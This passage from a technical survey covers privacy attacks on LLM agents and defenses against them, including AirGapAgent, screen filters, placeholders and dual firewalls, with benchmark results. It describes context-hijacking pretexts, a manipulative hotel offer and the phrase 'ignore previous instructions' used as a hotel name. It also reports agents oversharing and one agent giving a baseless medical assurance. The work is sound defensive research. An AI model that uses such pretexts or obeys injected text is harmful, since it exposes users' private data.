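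This matters because training and attacking are different optimization problems. Let $\ell_w(m)$ be the probability that a model with weights $w$ leaks when it receives message $m$. Training looks for weights that make leaks rare on average over a collection of messages $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker acts later, when the weights are fixed, and needs only one message that works:

$$\text{training: }\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_w(m)\right]\qquad\qquad\text{attack: }\max_m\;\ell_w(m)$$

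A model that leaks little data on average can still leak a lot in the worst case, especially when a message is unlike any in its training set. Zhang and Yang's consent rule worked against the attacks it was written for but failed against the next one their search found. They optimized a prompt, not a model's weights, so the result doesn't apply directly to training, but a model trained on a fixed set of situations could have the same weakness.

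Better knowledge of privacy norms would not stop models from disclosing private information. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) found that the internal activity of four small models distinguished appropriate from inappropriate disclosures almost perfectly. Yet one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. Adjusting its internal activity along the directions that represent the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle reduced the rate to 5%.

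That is a large improvement for a model that knows the norm and doesn't follow it. An attacker who lies about the situation causes a different problem, because even a model that follows the norm will share the diagnosis with anyone it believes is the user's doctor. Training can teach an agent to ask for proof or to withhold by default, but the agent still can't determine from training alone whether a particular claim is true.

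A second part of the *Loyal Agents* project gives some idea of how well training helps an agent resist misleading claims. The agent had to choose among options, such as financial products, after reading material that included fabricated endorsements or false urgency. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 58.6% of the time before training and 71.3% after it. Claude Opus 4.8, without this training, scored 87.9%. The choices did not involve disclosing user data, and some errors came from poor reasoning about genuine evidence. Still, the trained model chose wrongly in more than a quarter of cases, even though the misleading material was written in advance and not tailored to the model's weaknesses.

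The objection shows that an attacker can influence the decision, but how often this causes a leak has to be measured. The evidence has a gap for models trained specifically for privacy. The September 2026 attacks were run against general models with privacy prompts, and the four training projects did not include attacks of that kind. A direct test would run an automated search like Zhang and Yang's against a privacy-trained agent.

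This finding might depend on the reward used in training. A reward based on keyword search would miss the leak in the deletion attack, but an opponent that tries to guess private data from the result could notice it. Training like that of Huang and colleagues might therefore do better, though nobody has shown that it does.

### Three replies in favor of training

Developers have made models much better at resisting some attacks. OpenAI reported a sixfold drop in prompt-injection failures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is evidence that models can learn to resist text an attacker wrote. But the ratio doesn't give the remaining failure rate, since a sixfold drop could be from 6% to 1% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

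Training is also better suited to preventing prompt injection than context hijacking. An agent should never obey a command hidden in a hotel's web page, whatever the command says, so the right response is the same in every training example. With context hijacking, the right response varies, which fits Claude Sonnet 4's results in ConVerse, where it resisted unauthorized actions far better than requests for private data. Better resistance to prompt injection therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence of an equal improvement against context hijacking.

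Another reply is that people work under the same conditions. A hospital receptionist decides what to tell each caller based on the caller's story, and some callers lie. Hospitals still employ receptionists because the job needs judgment and most of the judgments are good. This reply seems right but incomplete. If the possibility of being deceived were enough to rule out using judgment, it would rule it out for people too.

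A model is more vulnerable than a receptionist in some respects. An attacker can practice on a publicly available model for as long as they like before approaching the real target, which is hard to do with a receptionist. A developer may also give the same model to millions of users, so a message that works on one agent has a fair chance of working on many others. And an agent that starts each conversation with no record of earlier attempts can't warn others or grow more suspicious after being fooled, as a receptionist can.

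The third reply is that training can cover situations nobody wrote a rule for. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* argues that strict separation can be infeasible when appropriate and inappropriate details are tangled together, as in an agent with broad access to a user's files. A search tool returns whatever is relevant, and if one email contains both the flight number and the reason for the trip, something has to decide which parts to use. The results on PrivacyLens support this reply, because its cases involve long histories of tool use, quite unlike the short scenarios in CI-RL's training data.

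Other evidence of transfer is weaker. Cheng and colleagues tested their models on ConfAIde, a benchmark in which a model summarizes a meeting for someone who missed a private discussion at its start, and must include the public information but leave out the secret. After training, all four models made fewer errors in these summaries. Mistral-7B's error rate fell from 95% to 80% or 68%, depending on which trained component the researchers used. When the models listed action items from the same meeting, every model's error rate stayed at 80% or higher.

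On PrincipalBench, an outside test of agents that deal with several parties, training reduced the leak rate of the Qwen3-4B model from *Loyal Agents* from 12.0% to 10.2% of cases. Other kinds of failure on that test fell much further. The benefits of training seem to extend to new situations, but how far is hard to predict from the original benchmark.

### Small failure rates and repeated attempts

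An agent that leaks in 1% of attacks sounds safe. Whether it is depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

At $p=1\%$ and $n=100$, this is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The attacker's chance of success passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Reducing the failure rate tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%. To keep the total risk over 100 attempts at 1%, the agent could fail only about once in 10,000 attempts. If one attacker writes to 100 users' agents, the same formula gives the chance that at least one user's data leaks.

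Real attempts are rarely independent. In the PrivAct tests, Cheng and colleagues sampled ten replies to each test case, and their most cautious version of Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 6.3% of individual replies. If leaks were independent, about 48% of cases would have had at least one leak in ten replies. The actual figure was 32.3%, because leaks were concentrated in certain cases. Nobody was attacking the model, yet sampling ten replies still raised the share of cases with a leak to about five times the single-reply rate.

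An attacker who keeps sending the same message to an agent that handles it well may therefore do worse than the formula predicts. An attacker who rewrites the message after each refusal may do better, because later attempts can be more likely to succeed than the first. A leak can't be undone, so refusing 99 times doesn't help the user if the agent reveals the diagnosis in its hundredth reply.

An attacker can learn more from a single reply by guessing repeatedly. Huang and colleagues had their attacker guess protected facts from each reply at four randomness settings. Together, the four sets of guesses recovered 26% to 39% more facts than any one set alone. The attacker can do this without sending the agent another message, so limiting the number of messages would not prevent it.

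## Removing data before the model sees it

An attacker can't extract a diagnosis from a model that never received it, no matter how many messages they send. A data minimizer applies this principle by selecting the data a task needs before the acting model sees any. AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian and colleagues designed to defend against context hijacking, is an early example.

### How AirGapAgent works

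1. The user states the task and names the third party before the agent has any contact with that party.
2. The minimizer, a language model, reads the task, the user's data and a privacy directive (a general preference, such as sharing whatever the goal requires). It decides field by field what is appropriate to share, gives its reasons, and then copies out the values of the approved fields.
3. Another language model receives the task and only those values, and it talks to the third party.
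4. If the third party asks for anything else, the request goes to the user, who can approve the release of that one item.

The paper also gives a formal condition for correct disclosure, which applies to any agent. As before, $q$ is the third party's question, $t$ the task, $U$ the user's data and $u$ the item in question. With $d$ for the privacy directive, the agent should behave like this:

$$A_d(q,t,U)=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } u\in U \text{ and sharing } u \text{ is appropriate given } q \text{ and } t\\[4pt] \varnothing & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

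In the hotel example, suppose the task is to book a room with breakfast. The personal agent should answer if the travel company's agent asks about dates or food allergies, but refuse ($\varnothing$) if it asks about mental health. The personal agent should also refuse if asked for a passport number, because $U$ doesn't contain one and the agent must not invent it.

The weak point is $q$, because the third party writes it. AirGapAgent therefore chooses the available data without looking at $q$:

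$$U_{\min}=M_d(t,U)\qquad\qquad A^{\text{AirGap}}_d(q,t,U)=A_d(q,t,U_{\min})$$

The third party's words never reach the minimizer $M_d$. The story about a hotel medical team may still mislead the conversational model, but that model can only share what is in $U_{\min}$, such as the dates and the allergy.

This sometimes makes the agent refuse a legitimate request. For example, the minimizer might leave out the user's home address, and the hotel might then truthfully say it needs one for the invoice. Step 4 is meant for needs like this, which come up mid-task. But it also passes the third party's story on to the user, who may be fooled by it too. The experiments did not test how well users judge these requests.

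### The 2024 results

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on 20 invented user profiles. In the main test, the agent answered the third party's single question by choosing among the true value, two false ones and a refusal. The table compares AirGapAgent with the plain agent, which uses one model with access to the whole profile. The last column shows the share of task-relevant data that each agent gave when the third party asked plainly.

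| Model | Private data protected under attack, plain agent | Private data protected under attack, AirGapAgent | Private data protected without attack, AirGapAgent | Relevant data shared, plain agent and AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 97.2% | 98.9% and 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 97.6% | 74.1% and 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 97.0% | 79.6% and 78.9% |
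| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 95.7% | 87.1% and 83.2% |

The attack can't reach the minimizer, so the drops in protection under attack come from private data that the minimizer wrongly passed on. The design therefore protects data from an attacker about as well as its minimizer filters it. With GPT-4, protection fell from 97.0% to 86.8% because the conversational model withheld such data when the third party simply asked for it but disclosed it when given a reason.

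Gemini Ultra's results are inflated because the same model produced the labels used to score them. A minimizer can match its own earlier labels and still be wrong about what information a hotel needs.

On the full test, Gemini Ultra protected 93.2% of private data under attack, compared with 33.1% for the plain agent. When it had to answer in its own words instead of picking an option, the score fell to 84.2%. Part of the drop probably comes from the scoring, which looked for the words "Refuse to answer". The minimizer removed pet ownership every time it should have, yet only 30% of the answers about pets counted as protected. The agent can't have read out the entry in the other 70%, so it must have guessed, made something up or refused in other words.

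The models are so old and the test so simple that the exact percentages are weak evidence about a current agent. The large gap between the two designs is more informative because it follows from what each conversational model had in its context.

### What the separation guarantees

AirGapAgent guarantees that the third party can't extract data from the conversational model if that model never received it. Repeated attempts don't raise the chance of obtaining that data. The third party can still infer other details from what it does receive, such as the user's full name from an email address that contains it.

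The guarantee holds only if the conversational model has no other route to the data. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that web agents given only the details a task needed often fetched more from the user's files or logged-in accounts to fill in a form. A minimizer therefore has to control everything the agent can reach, including through its tools.

The design also assumes that the task description and the user's data are trustworthy. That is reasonable for a profile the user filled in, but not for a mailbox, which contains text written by other people. If the minimizer has to read the mailbox, the travel company could still influence it by sending an email in advance claiming that hotels need medical histories.

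Real mailboxes are also harder because an email has no labeled values for the minimizer to go through one by one. The test profiles were lists of these values, like an age or an allergy, and the paper acknowledges that this avoids the problem of representing everything an agent might know about someone.

Even with labeled values, the minimizer made mistakes. It always removed Social Security numbers, medications and sexual orientation when the task didn't call for them, and it removed mental health conditions 97% of the time. But it removed age only 50% of the time and weekly exercise hours only 40%. The errors were mostly in data that seems harmless, which is better than missing more sensitive data, though a determined attacker could collect all of it.

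The minimizer removed much less private data when the task description was vague. It removed 89.6% when given a specific task, but only 56.9% when the description gave just a general area, such as health care or recommendations. Overall protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. For movie recommendations, the share removed fell from 94.3% to 34.8%. A user who says "sort out my travel" may therefore get far less protection than one who asks for a room in a particular hotel. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) still lists working out what data a task requires from an ordinary-language description as an open problem for agents.

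Some data, such as the guest's maximum budget, is useful to the agent but shouldn't reach the third party. AirGapAgent doesn't handle such data well. If the minimizer passes the budget to the agent, the third party can try to extract it, but if the minimizer withholds it, the agent can't tell whether an offer is affordable. Giving the agent a rough price range would reduce the damage but wouldn't solve the problem.

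The design also cannot control what recipients do with data that was properly shared with them. The hotel can sell the guest's dates to an advertiser or keep a record of the allergy for years.

### Filters between the device and a remote model

Designs from 2025 and 2026 remove data at other points in the agent loop. AirGapAgent protects the user from the outsider in the conversation, while several later designs protect the user from the company that runs the model. They assume that the company does its job correctly but may keep and study whatever it receives.

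| Where the data is removed | What it hides | From whom | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Fields irrelevant to the stated task | The conversational model, and so the third party | Answer a proper request for a missing field without asking the user |
| Before a screen leaves the device | Items irrelevant to the task | The company running the remote model | Use an item the filter wrongly removed |
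| Just before a tool runs | Details the tool doesn't need | The tool's operator | Use tool features that depend on those details |
| Wherever private values appear (placeholders) | The values themselves | The company running the model | Reason about a value it can't read |

Screen filters are for agents that operate a phone or computer by reading the display. Many of these agents send a description of everything on the screen to a remote model, which picks the next button to press. If a user asks the agent to answer an email while a notification is showing a login code, the company running the model can receive the code too.

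In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a specialized model to screen this material on the device. The model scores each item from 0 to 10 on how sensitive it is ($s$) and how necessary it is to the task ($n$). A fixed rule then removes items with $n$ below 1, masks the content of remaining items with $s$ of 5 or more, and leaves the rest unchanged. Masking lets the agent see that a password field exists without seeing the password.

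In training, an error in the predicted necessity $\hat{n}$ costs

$$\left(1+\lambda\cdot\frac{s}{10}\cdot\left(1-\frac{n}{10}\right)\right)\left|n-\hat{n}\right|$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant the developer sets. For a harmless button ($s=0$), the multiplier is 1. For a login code that the task doesn't need ($s=10$, $n=0$), it is $1+\lambda$, so training pushes hardest against the mistakes that would expose something sensitive for no benefit.

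On 662 test cases with planted codes, passwords and private messages, MINIM let through 10.1% of the sensitive material that the tasks didn't need, weighted by sensitivity and length. It kept 99.3% of the buttons and input fields that the tasks required. Seven general-purpose models prompted to do the same scoring let through 19.4% to 31.2% of the sensitive material, so training for privacy can improve isolation too. The largest of the seven, Llama-3.3-70B, did worst.

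The MINIM test counted which items remained but did not check whether an agent could complete the task with them. Other experiments suggest that some tasks fail. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) reports that agents did worse than with the full screen, even when they could still see all the private data their tasks needed. In *CORE*, a 2025 design, a model on the phone ranks sections of the screen and the remote model chooses an item from the top-ranked section. This exposed up to 55.6% less screen content, with slightly fewer tasks completed.

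Screen filters lack AirGapAgent's guarantee because they run at every step and read pages that third parties wrote, whereas AirGapAgent's minimizer runs once, before the third party has said anything. A malicious page could describe the login code as necessary for the task so that the filter leaves it visible. Yu and colleagues don't claim to protect against such attacks or against the gradual build-up of exposed data over a long task.

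How much to remove also depends on the model that receives the rest. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) measured the least private information a user could reveal and still get a useful answer. The amount varied by model and dataset, and more capable models needed less. A minimizer tuned for one model may therefore send more than a newer, more capable model needs.

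*ToolMinimize* (2026) instead removes data after the model has seen it. Before each tool call runs, it inspects what the model has written and removes details the tool doesn't need. This limits only what the tool's operator learns. The design works best when the tool's description specifies the minimum data required. Otherwise, it relies on which fields are listed as required or optional, so an operator who marks every field as required would presumably receive them all.

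### Placeholders instead of real values

Removing a payment card number from the model's context prevents the agent from paying for the room. But the model doesn't need to know the number, only that one exists and where it should go. Several designs therefore give the model a placeholder and have trusted code insert the real value. *AOHP* (2026), an agent system built into a device's operating system, does this roughly as follows:

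1. Before the model reads a page, file or message, code on the device replaces the card number with a label that states its type, such as "payment card", and a random identifier. The real number goes into a protected store.
2. The model writes an action that uses the label, for example to enter the payment card in the hotel's form.
3. Trusted code looks up the number and fills in the form directly.
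4. If the result contains sensitive data, the model receives another placeholder.

A placeholder has to preserve enough information for the model to work with. Xia and Park (2026) tested this in *SlotGuard* on 200 tasks with four models, using the file locations and passwords that an office or programming agent handles. When they replaced every private value with a generic word, each model completed only 2.5% of the tasks. SlotGuard hides the private parts of a file's location but keeps its general folder and file type, and it swaps each password for a fake one in the same format. With these substitutes, the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks, compared with 93.5% to 100% using the real data. In a separate test, SlotGuard hid all 852 planted passwords and keys, although Xia and Park don't promise that it will recognize every sensitive value outside such tests.

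The same value can also appear in several forms. *Anonymization-Enhanced Privacy Protection for Mobile GUI Agents* (Zhao, Zou et al., 2026) describes a method that replaces private text on a phone's screen with placeholders that stay the same from step to step. A system that reuses placeholders by matching the text may treat a full home address on one screen and an abbreviated street name on the next as unrelated. It also can't supply just the city when a form requires only that.

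*PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) handles this by keeping one record per address and linking the address's different forms to that record. The model can then output a reference to the city, which code on the device fills in. In two settings with tasks that required such references, the agent completed 17 and 20 out of 30 tasks with PrivacyGuard, compared with 8 and 7 when the system reused placeholders only for exact matches. When two outside models tried to recover the hidden values from five consecutive screens and instructions, PrivacyGuard leaked between 34% and 83% less than Zhao and colleagues' system, depending on the language and the model. However, the agent still failed at least a third of the tasks, and the placeholders reveal some information, such as a value's type and whether two screens refer to the same value.

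Placeholders don't work when the task depends on what the value means. An agent that sees only "allergy 1" can copy it into a booking form but can't tell whether the breakfast menu is safe. It also can't judge whether a hotel is close to a hidden home address, or write a sensitive letter about a hidden diagnosis. These methods also mostly cover only text, a criticism that *CAPED* (2026) makes of the system by Zhao and colleagues. A recognizable face in a photo has no obvious placeholder that would let an agent do much with it.

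Placeholders alone don't defend against context hijacking, because they hide a value from the model but not from the third party. If the travel company's agent persuades the model that the hotel needs a diagnosis, the model can put the diagnosis placeholder in the booking form, and trusted code will insert the real diagnosis. Yuan and Li leave the choice of action and recipient to the rest of the agent.

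Placeholders make a defense easier to build because every real value has to pass through the code that inserts it, and that code can check where the value is going. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that makes this check. The user refers to private data by name, for example by asking whether "my age" allows them to vote, and GAAP looks up the value in a private store when it carries out the plan. It also keeps a list of which items the user has allowed each outside party to receive. If the agent is about to send a passport number to an airline for the first time, GAAP stops to ask the user for permission and records the answer.

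In tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to extract data but lowered the share of completed tasks by up to 10%. The model can still see some values when planning its next step requires intermediate results, so GAAP restricts disclosure to third parties more strictly than disclosure to the model. Its permissions are also broad. Once the user lets the airline have the passport number for a check-in, GAAP will send it to the same airline again without asking, even for a request unrelated to a flight.

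## Firewalls between the agent, the user's data and other agents

AirGapAgent either shares each piece of data in full or withholds it, so it has no good way to handle data such as the user's budget. It also lets the third party send any message to the model that holds the approved data. The dual-firewall architecture, published in its current form in June 2026, addresses both problems. One firewall rewrites every message from an outside agent before the personal agent reads it. The other removes detail from the user's data before the personal agent receives it.

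### Turning messages into form fields

The first firewall, the language converter, works like a booking form. For each kind of task it has a closed list of fields (between 112 and 217 in the versions tested), such as a hotel's star rating, its price per night and whether it needs to know about dietary requirements. Each message goes through three steps:

1. A language model reads the outside agent's message and rewrites it as field names and values.
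2. Ordinary code, called the verifier, checks the result. It drops any field that isn't on the list, any choice that isn't among the permitted options, and any number or date of the wrong type or outside its range.
3. Names that nobody could list in advance, such as a hotel's, become identifiers like hotel_3. The code stores the real name and puts it back when the personal agent replies.

The model in step 1 reads the attacker's words, so the attacker may be able to manipulate it. The protection comes from the verifier. If $m$ is the outside message, $C$ the converting model, $V$ the verifier (including the replacement of names) and $\mathcal{L}$ the set of messages that the permitted fields can express, then

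$$V(C(m))\in\mathcal{L}\quad\text{for every possible } m$$

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the reasoning behind a similar design. An instruction needs free text, so an integer or a yes/no value can't contain one. The agent sees a hotel named "ignore previous instructions" as hotel_3.

Other designs called firewalls don't have this property. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a language model reads whatever a tool returns, deletes anything that looks like an injected command and passes the rest to the agent in the original format. The agent still reads text that an outsider may have written, so its safety depends on the cleaning model detecting the attack.

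### Coarsening the user's data

The second firewall sits between the agent and the user's records. When the agent looks something up, the result $x$ goes first to a separate language model, which also has a set of rules $\mathcal{R}$ for the type of task. The agent receives only the coarsened version:

$$\tilde{x}=F(x,\mathcal{R})$$

This model decides how much of each record to pass on without seeing the outside agent's messages or the personal agent's query. The outside agent may still influence which records the personal agent looks up, but it can't send the model arguments for sharing more of them.

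For a family vacation, the travel rules turn exact ages into "adult" or "child" and a street address in Paris into "Paris area". They reduce two medical checkups to two dates when the father isn't available. They block passport details and emergency contacts but let through a strawberry allergy, because restaurants need to know about it.

A developer could instead tell the agent to use vaguer wording. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated social networks, found that agents given phrases to substitute for private details began to mention topics they would otherwise have left out, so partial leaks increased. Coarsening the data beforehand at least keeps the exact detail out of the agent's context. But a vague phrase about someone's health can still disclose too much, and some topics should not be passed on at all.

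### A manipulative hotel offer

In one of the designers' examples, a travel agent sends a message offering the Marriott Potsdamer Platz, a four-star hotel in Berlin, for March 15–18 at €145 a night with breakfast. The agent adds that the user seems to work in tech and asks for the employer's name, saying that many companies have corporate rates that save 15–20%. It also asks about the user's typical travel budget.

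The converting model turns all of this into fields, including one for the request for the employer's name and one describing the possible savings. The verifier keeps the dates, stars, price and breakfast. It drops the employer request and the sales talk because neither has a field on the list. The list does have a field for the budget question, "budget confirmation needed", so the verifier keeps it with the value "yes". The agent sees an offer from hotel_1 and a request for a budget.

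Suppose the agent then looks up the budget, and the record lists €8,000 for this trip, €3,000 golf clubs and the cost of last year's vacation. The data firewall passes on the €8,000 and removes the other spending. The agent replies with the budget and chooses hotel_1, and code restores the hotel's real name before the message goes out.

The travel agent never receives the user's workplace, but it does receive the full trip budget, because the travel rules allow sharing the stated amount. The architecture can replace a budget with a range, but only if the rules require one.

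Deleting a question can also lead the agent to make unfounded claims. In one test conversation, the provider asked about a traveler's prescriptions before clearing the traveler for climbing and diving. The list had no field for prescriptions, so the agent received only a note that no special requests were needed. It then told the provider that the traveler had no special medical requirements that would affect the activities, although the traveler's records listed an antidepressant and antihistamines. The judge correctly recorded no leak, but the agent had given a medical assurance without any basis.

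### Learning the rules

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the list of fields and the data rules using example conversations from two of the four invented users in each ConVerse domain.

The model built the list of fields from honest conversations only. It identified the kinds of information the two sides exchanged and, where possible, listed the values each field could take. Including attacks might have added a field such as "full medical history", which no honest booking needs and which attackers could then use to request that information.

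To write the data rules, the model compared honest conversations with attacks. It needed both because rules based only on honest conversations tend to allow too much, since agents overshare even when nobody is attacking them, while rules based only on attacks would block information the task needs. The designers used 21 privacy attacks and 17 security attacks as examples and did not correct the resulting rules by hand. The rules ran to 54 lines for insurance, 109 for travel and 203 for real estate.

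### Protection on ConVerse

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and domain | Privacy attacks, no firewalls | Privacy attacks, both firewalls | Security attacks, no firewalls | Security attacks, both firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, travel | 88.5% ± 3.5 | 7.8% ± 3.7 | 55.3% ± 9.9 | 3.3% ± 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, travel | 67.2% ± 6.4 | 9.2% ± 4.1 | 32.6% ± 9.6 | 2.3% ± 3.7 |
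| Claude Sonnet 4, travel | 55.8% ± 6.7 | 7.3% ± 3.6 | 4.4% ± 4.5 | 1.1% ± 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, travel | 27.6% ± 5.2 | 8.1% ± 3.8 | 19.0% ± 7.8 | 1.2% ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5, all three domains | 84.7% ± 2.7 | 10.2% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 6.0 | 3.4% ± 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, all three domains | 72.9% ± 3.7 | 16.8% ± 3.3 | 10.7% ± 3.9 | 4.2% ± 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three domains | 37.9% ± 3.9 | 10.2% ± 3.0 | 23.9% ± 5.3 | 1.0% ± 1.7 |

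The privacy gains are far too large to be chance, and the agents still completed most of their plans. On travel, the four models end up at nearly the same leak rate despite very different starting points. The designers take this as a sign that protection no longer depends on the model, but the results for all three domains don't fully support that. Across those domains, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked in 16.8% of attacks, clearly more than the other two models tested there. Its travel rate was only 7.3%, so it must have leaked considerably more in insurance and real estate.

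Some features of the test may make the firewalls look more effective than they are. Two of the three people who built ConVerse also worked on the firewalls. The same model played both the personal agent and its attacker, so a difference between models may partly reflect how well each one attacks. ConVerse also instructs the attacker to drop an attempt after a few turns of resistance, so the figures don't show what a persistent attacker who had studied the list of fields could obtain.

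The designers also tested each firewall alone with GPT-5 on travel. Privacy attacks succeeded 29.3% of the time (± 6.1) with only the data firewall and 20.7% (± 5.5) with only the language converter. If the two failed independently, the success rate with both in place would be

$$88.5\%\times\frac{29.3}{88.5}\times\frac{20.7}{88.5}\approx 6.9\%$$

The observed 7.8% is close to this, so the two firewalls don't seem to be mostly redundant. Against security attacks, the converter provided almost all of the protection. By itself, it reduced the success rate to 1.1% (± 2.9), compared with 30.8% (± 9.3) for the data firewall.

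Rules learned from two travelers' conversations also protected two new travelers. GPT-5 leaked in 9.1% (± 5.8) of attacks on the new travelers and 6.4% (± 4.7) of attacks on the original ones. All four models did slightly worse on the new travelers, but the differences are within the margins of error. Two new users in one domain is a small test, and real users are likely to vary more.

Halving or quartering the number of example conversations also made little difference. At most one privacy attack and one security attack succeeded, though the test had only 12 of each.

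### Coarsening compared with yes-or-no filtering

The designers built a version of AirGapAgent for ConVerse to find out how much coarsening adds. GPT-5 judged beforehand whether each item in the user's records was relevant to the trip, then passed it on in full or blocked it. These are the shares of privacy attacks that succeeded:

| Data the attacker wanted | Yes-or-no filter | Both firewalls |
|---|---|---|
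| Related to the task and useful | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| Related but private | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Unrelated | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| All privacy attacks | 67.3% | 5.5% |

The first row best shows why coarsening helps. A home address is relevant to a trip, so a relevance filter lets the whole address through, and an attacker can get it by asking. Coarsening the address to "London area" hides the exact location but leaves enough detail to plan the journey.

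The overall gap overstates the benefit of coarsening, because the yes-or-no filter had no language converter. A closer comparison is the data firewall alone, which allowed 29.3% of attacks on a larger set of travelers. The test also used only the two travelers whose conversations had shaped the rules. In addition, the filter received a broad task description covering activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance. Broad descriptions are a known weakness of AirGapAgent, which may be why the filter let through so much unrelated data. Even so, the data firewall's 29.3% is less than half the filter's 67.3%.

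### What the firewalls guarantee and what still leaks

The guarantee covers what enters the personal agent through the message channel. No attack can get an outside agent's free text through that channel, provided the verifier's code is correct and none of the listed fields can carry free text. This guarantee doesn't depend on experiments.

The data firewall does not provide the same certainty about which data leaves. It uses a language model to apply rules written by another language model, and the evidence that it usually removes the right details comes from tests. The designers reviewed all the remaining failures and found none in which an attacker defeated the verifier or reached the data firewall. Nearly all the privacy failures had one of two causes.

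In most of these leaks, the agent shared an appropriate type of information in too much detail. One agent disclosed "rock climbing and scuba diving" where the answer key allowed only "high-risk adventure activities". Another gave exact amounts in euros where a range would have been enough. Some of these cases are debatable, since an insurer could reasonably want to know which sports it is covering. Part of the remaining leak rate therefore reflects disagreement with the answer key.

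In the other cases, a permitted field contained more than its name suggested. The insurance rules allow recent claim history, but the records described past claims in free text that included specific equipment and the sums involved, so those details passed through too.

Coarsened details can also identify someone when combined. A family of four from the Paris area with a strawberry allergy, a wheelchair user and two specific unavailable dates may be unique. The firewall coarsens each field separately and does not calculate what the fields reveal together.

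About three-quarters of the remaining security failures were sales of things the user didn't want, mostly in insurance. An unnecessary add-on is a valid product with a valid price, so the verifier doesn't reject it. In the rest, the agent made the mistake on its own. For example, when asked to tell a manager that the user would be unavailable, it emailed the manager details of the user's vacation.

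A hotel can also lie in the permitted fields, for example by claiming five stars at €30 a night. Removing the sales talk may make the lie harder to notice, because the agent loses cues that might have made it suspicious. The designers suggest checking such values against trusted sources, but they didn't test this.

Like AirGapAgent, the design assumes that nobody has planted instructions in the user's own records. It suits tasks like travel booking, where a fixed list of fields can express most of what the two sides need. Open-ended work such as writing or programming would need many more free-text fields, and replacing that text with identifiers could make the messages useless.

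### Filters on outgoing text

Many systems instead check what the agent is about to send. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses a language model to compare each response with lists of permitted and prohibited behavior before the user sees it. The main argument for such a filter is that it may stop a bad response even after an attack has influenced the agent. It could also catch private details that an earlier filter missed.

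The simplest firewall searches outgoing actions for known secrets. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested code that blocks an action if it contains a particular secret and the destination isn't trusted. The code stopped every plain-text leak, but the paper points out that this is true by definition, because the test counted as leaks exactly the actions the code blocks. The code would miss a secret that had been paraphrased or encoded.

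*Multi-Agent Firewall Architecture for Privacy Protection of Sensitive Data* (García Cuesta, Mateo Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián, 2026) describes a system that combines fixed detectors with a language model to catch sensitive text on its way from a user's browser or software to an AI service. Its best configuration had an F1 score of 94.93%, a measure that combines how much of the sensitive material a detector finds with how often its alarms are right. The score does not measure whether the recipient was entitled to the information, which contextual integrity also requires a system to consider.

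A language model used as a filter can recognize paraphrases, but if it reads the conversation, it also reads the attacker's pretext. For this reason, the dual-firewall design puts its data filter before the agent. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a user's screen, isolates its outgoing filter from screen content and the user's speech. An attacker then can't influence the filter directly, but the filter can only match fixed words and patterns. When used alone, it blocked all output in the sensitive test cases, and the researchers treat it as a backstop for other controls.

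A blocked message also has to be replaced. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the agent has to rewrite it, so the task returns to the model that wrote the bad one. In the paper's example, someone asks for a colleague's schedule along with her credit score and "masked" home address. Before the researchers optimized their defenses, an outgoing filter, a privacy prompt and a separate model that advised the agent all failed to recognize the request as hostile.

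Shim and colleagues add that checking an outgoing message for textual similarity to private records fails when the message is short or rearranged. A filter also needs to be able to stop the action. PrivacyChecker, which their deletion attack defeated, is only advisory, so the agent can still make a transfer that PrivacyChecker has rejected.

The same paper reports poor results for a defense it calls FAN-LCF, after the dual-firewall design (FAN) and its language converter (LCF). The defense leaked 62.2% of sensitive items under the shared-work attack, 54.2% under the deletion attack and 63.9% under the split-channel attack, and it completed only 25.1% of harmless requests. These figures should not count against the full architecture, because Shim and colleagues switched off the data firewall, reasoning that the agent in their scenarios legitimately holds the data. They also describe the remaining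 part as a filter that classifies outgoing information, although the converter restructures incoming messages, as they acknowledge in their appendix.

If the description is accurate, the results are evidence about an outgoing filter. If the tests did include the converter, the low completion rate could be due to a list of fields that didn't suit the conversations. In either case, nobody has reported how both firewalls together would handle these three attacks. The shared page would be especially hard to handle, because its text reaches the agent through a document tool, and the designers have tested the converter only on messages from another agent.

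## Access control and information-flow models from computer security

The problem of limiting what a program can do with someone's data arose before language models, when several people began sharing one computer. From the early 1970s, researchers developed access control models, which determine who may read or change a piece of data, and information-flow models, which determine where the data may go afterward.

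### The access matrix and least privilege

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described access control as a table. Each row is a domain, meaning a user or program with its own set of permissions. Each column is an object that needs protection, and each cell lists what the domain may do to the object. Part of the matrix for the hotel booking might look like this:

| | User's calendar | Medical note | Booking form |
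|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent | read, write | read | write |
| Clinic's software | none | read, write | none |
| Travel company's agent | none | none | read |

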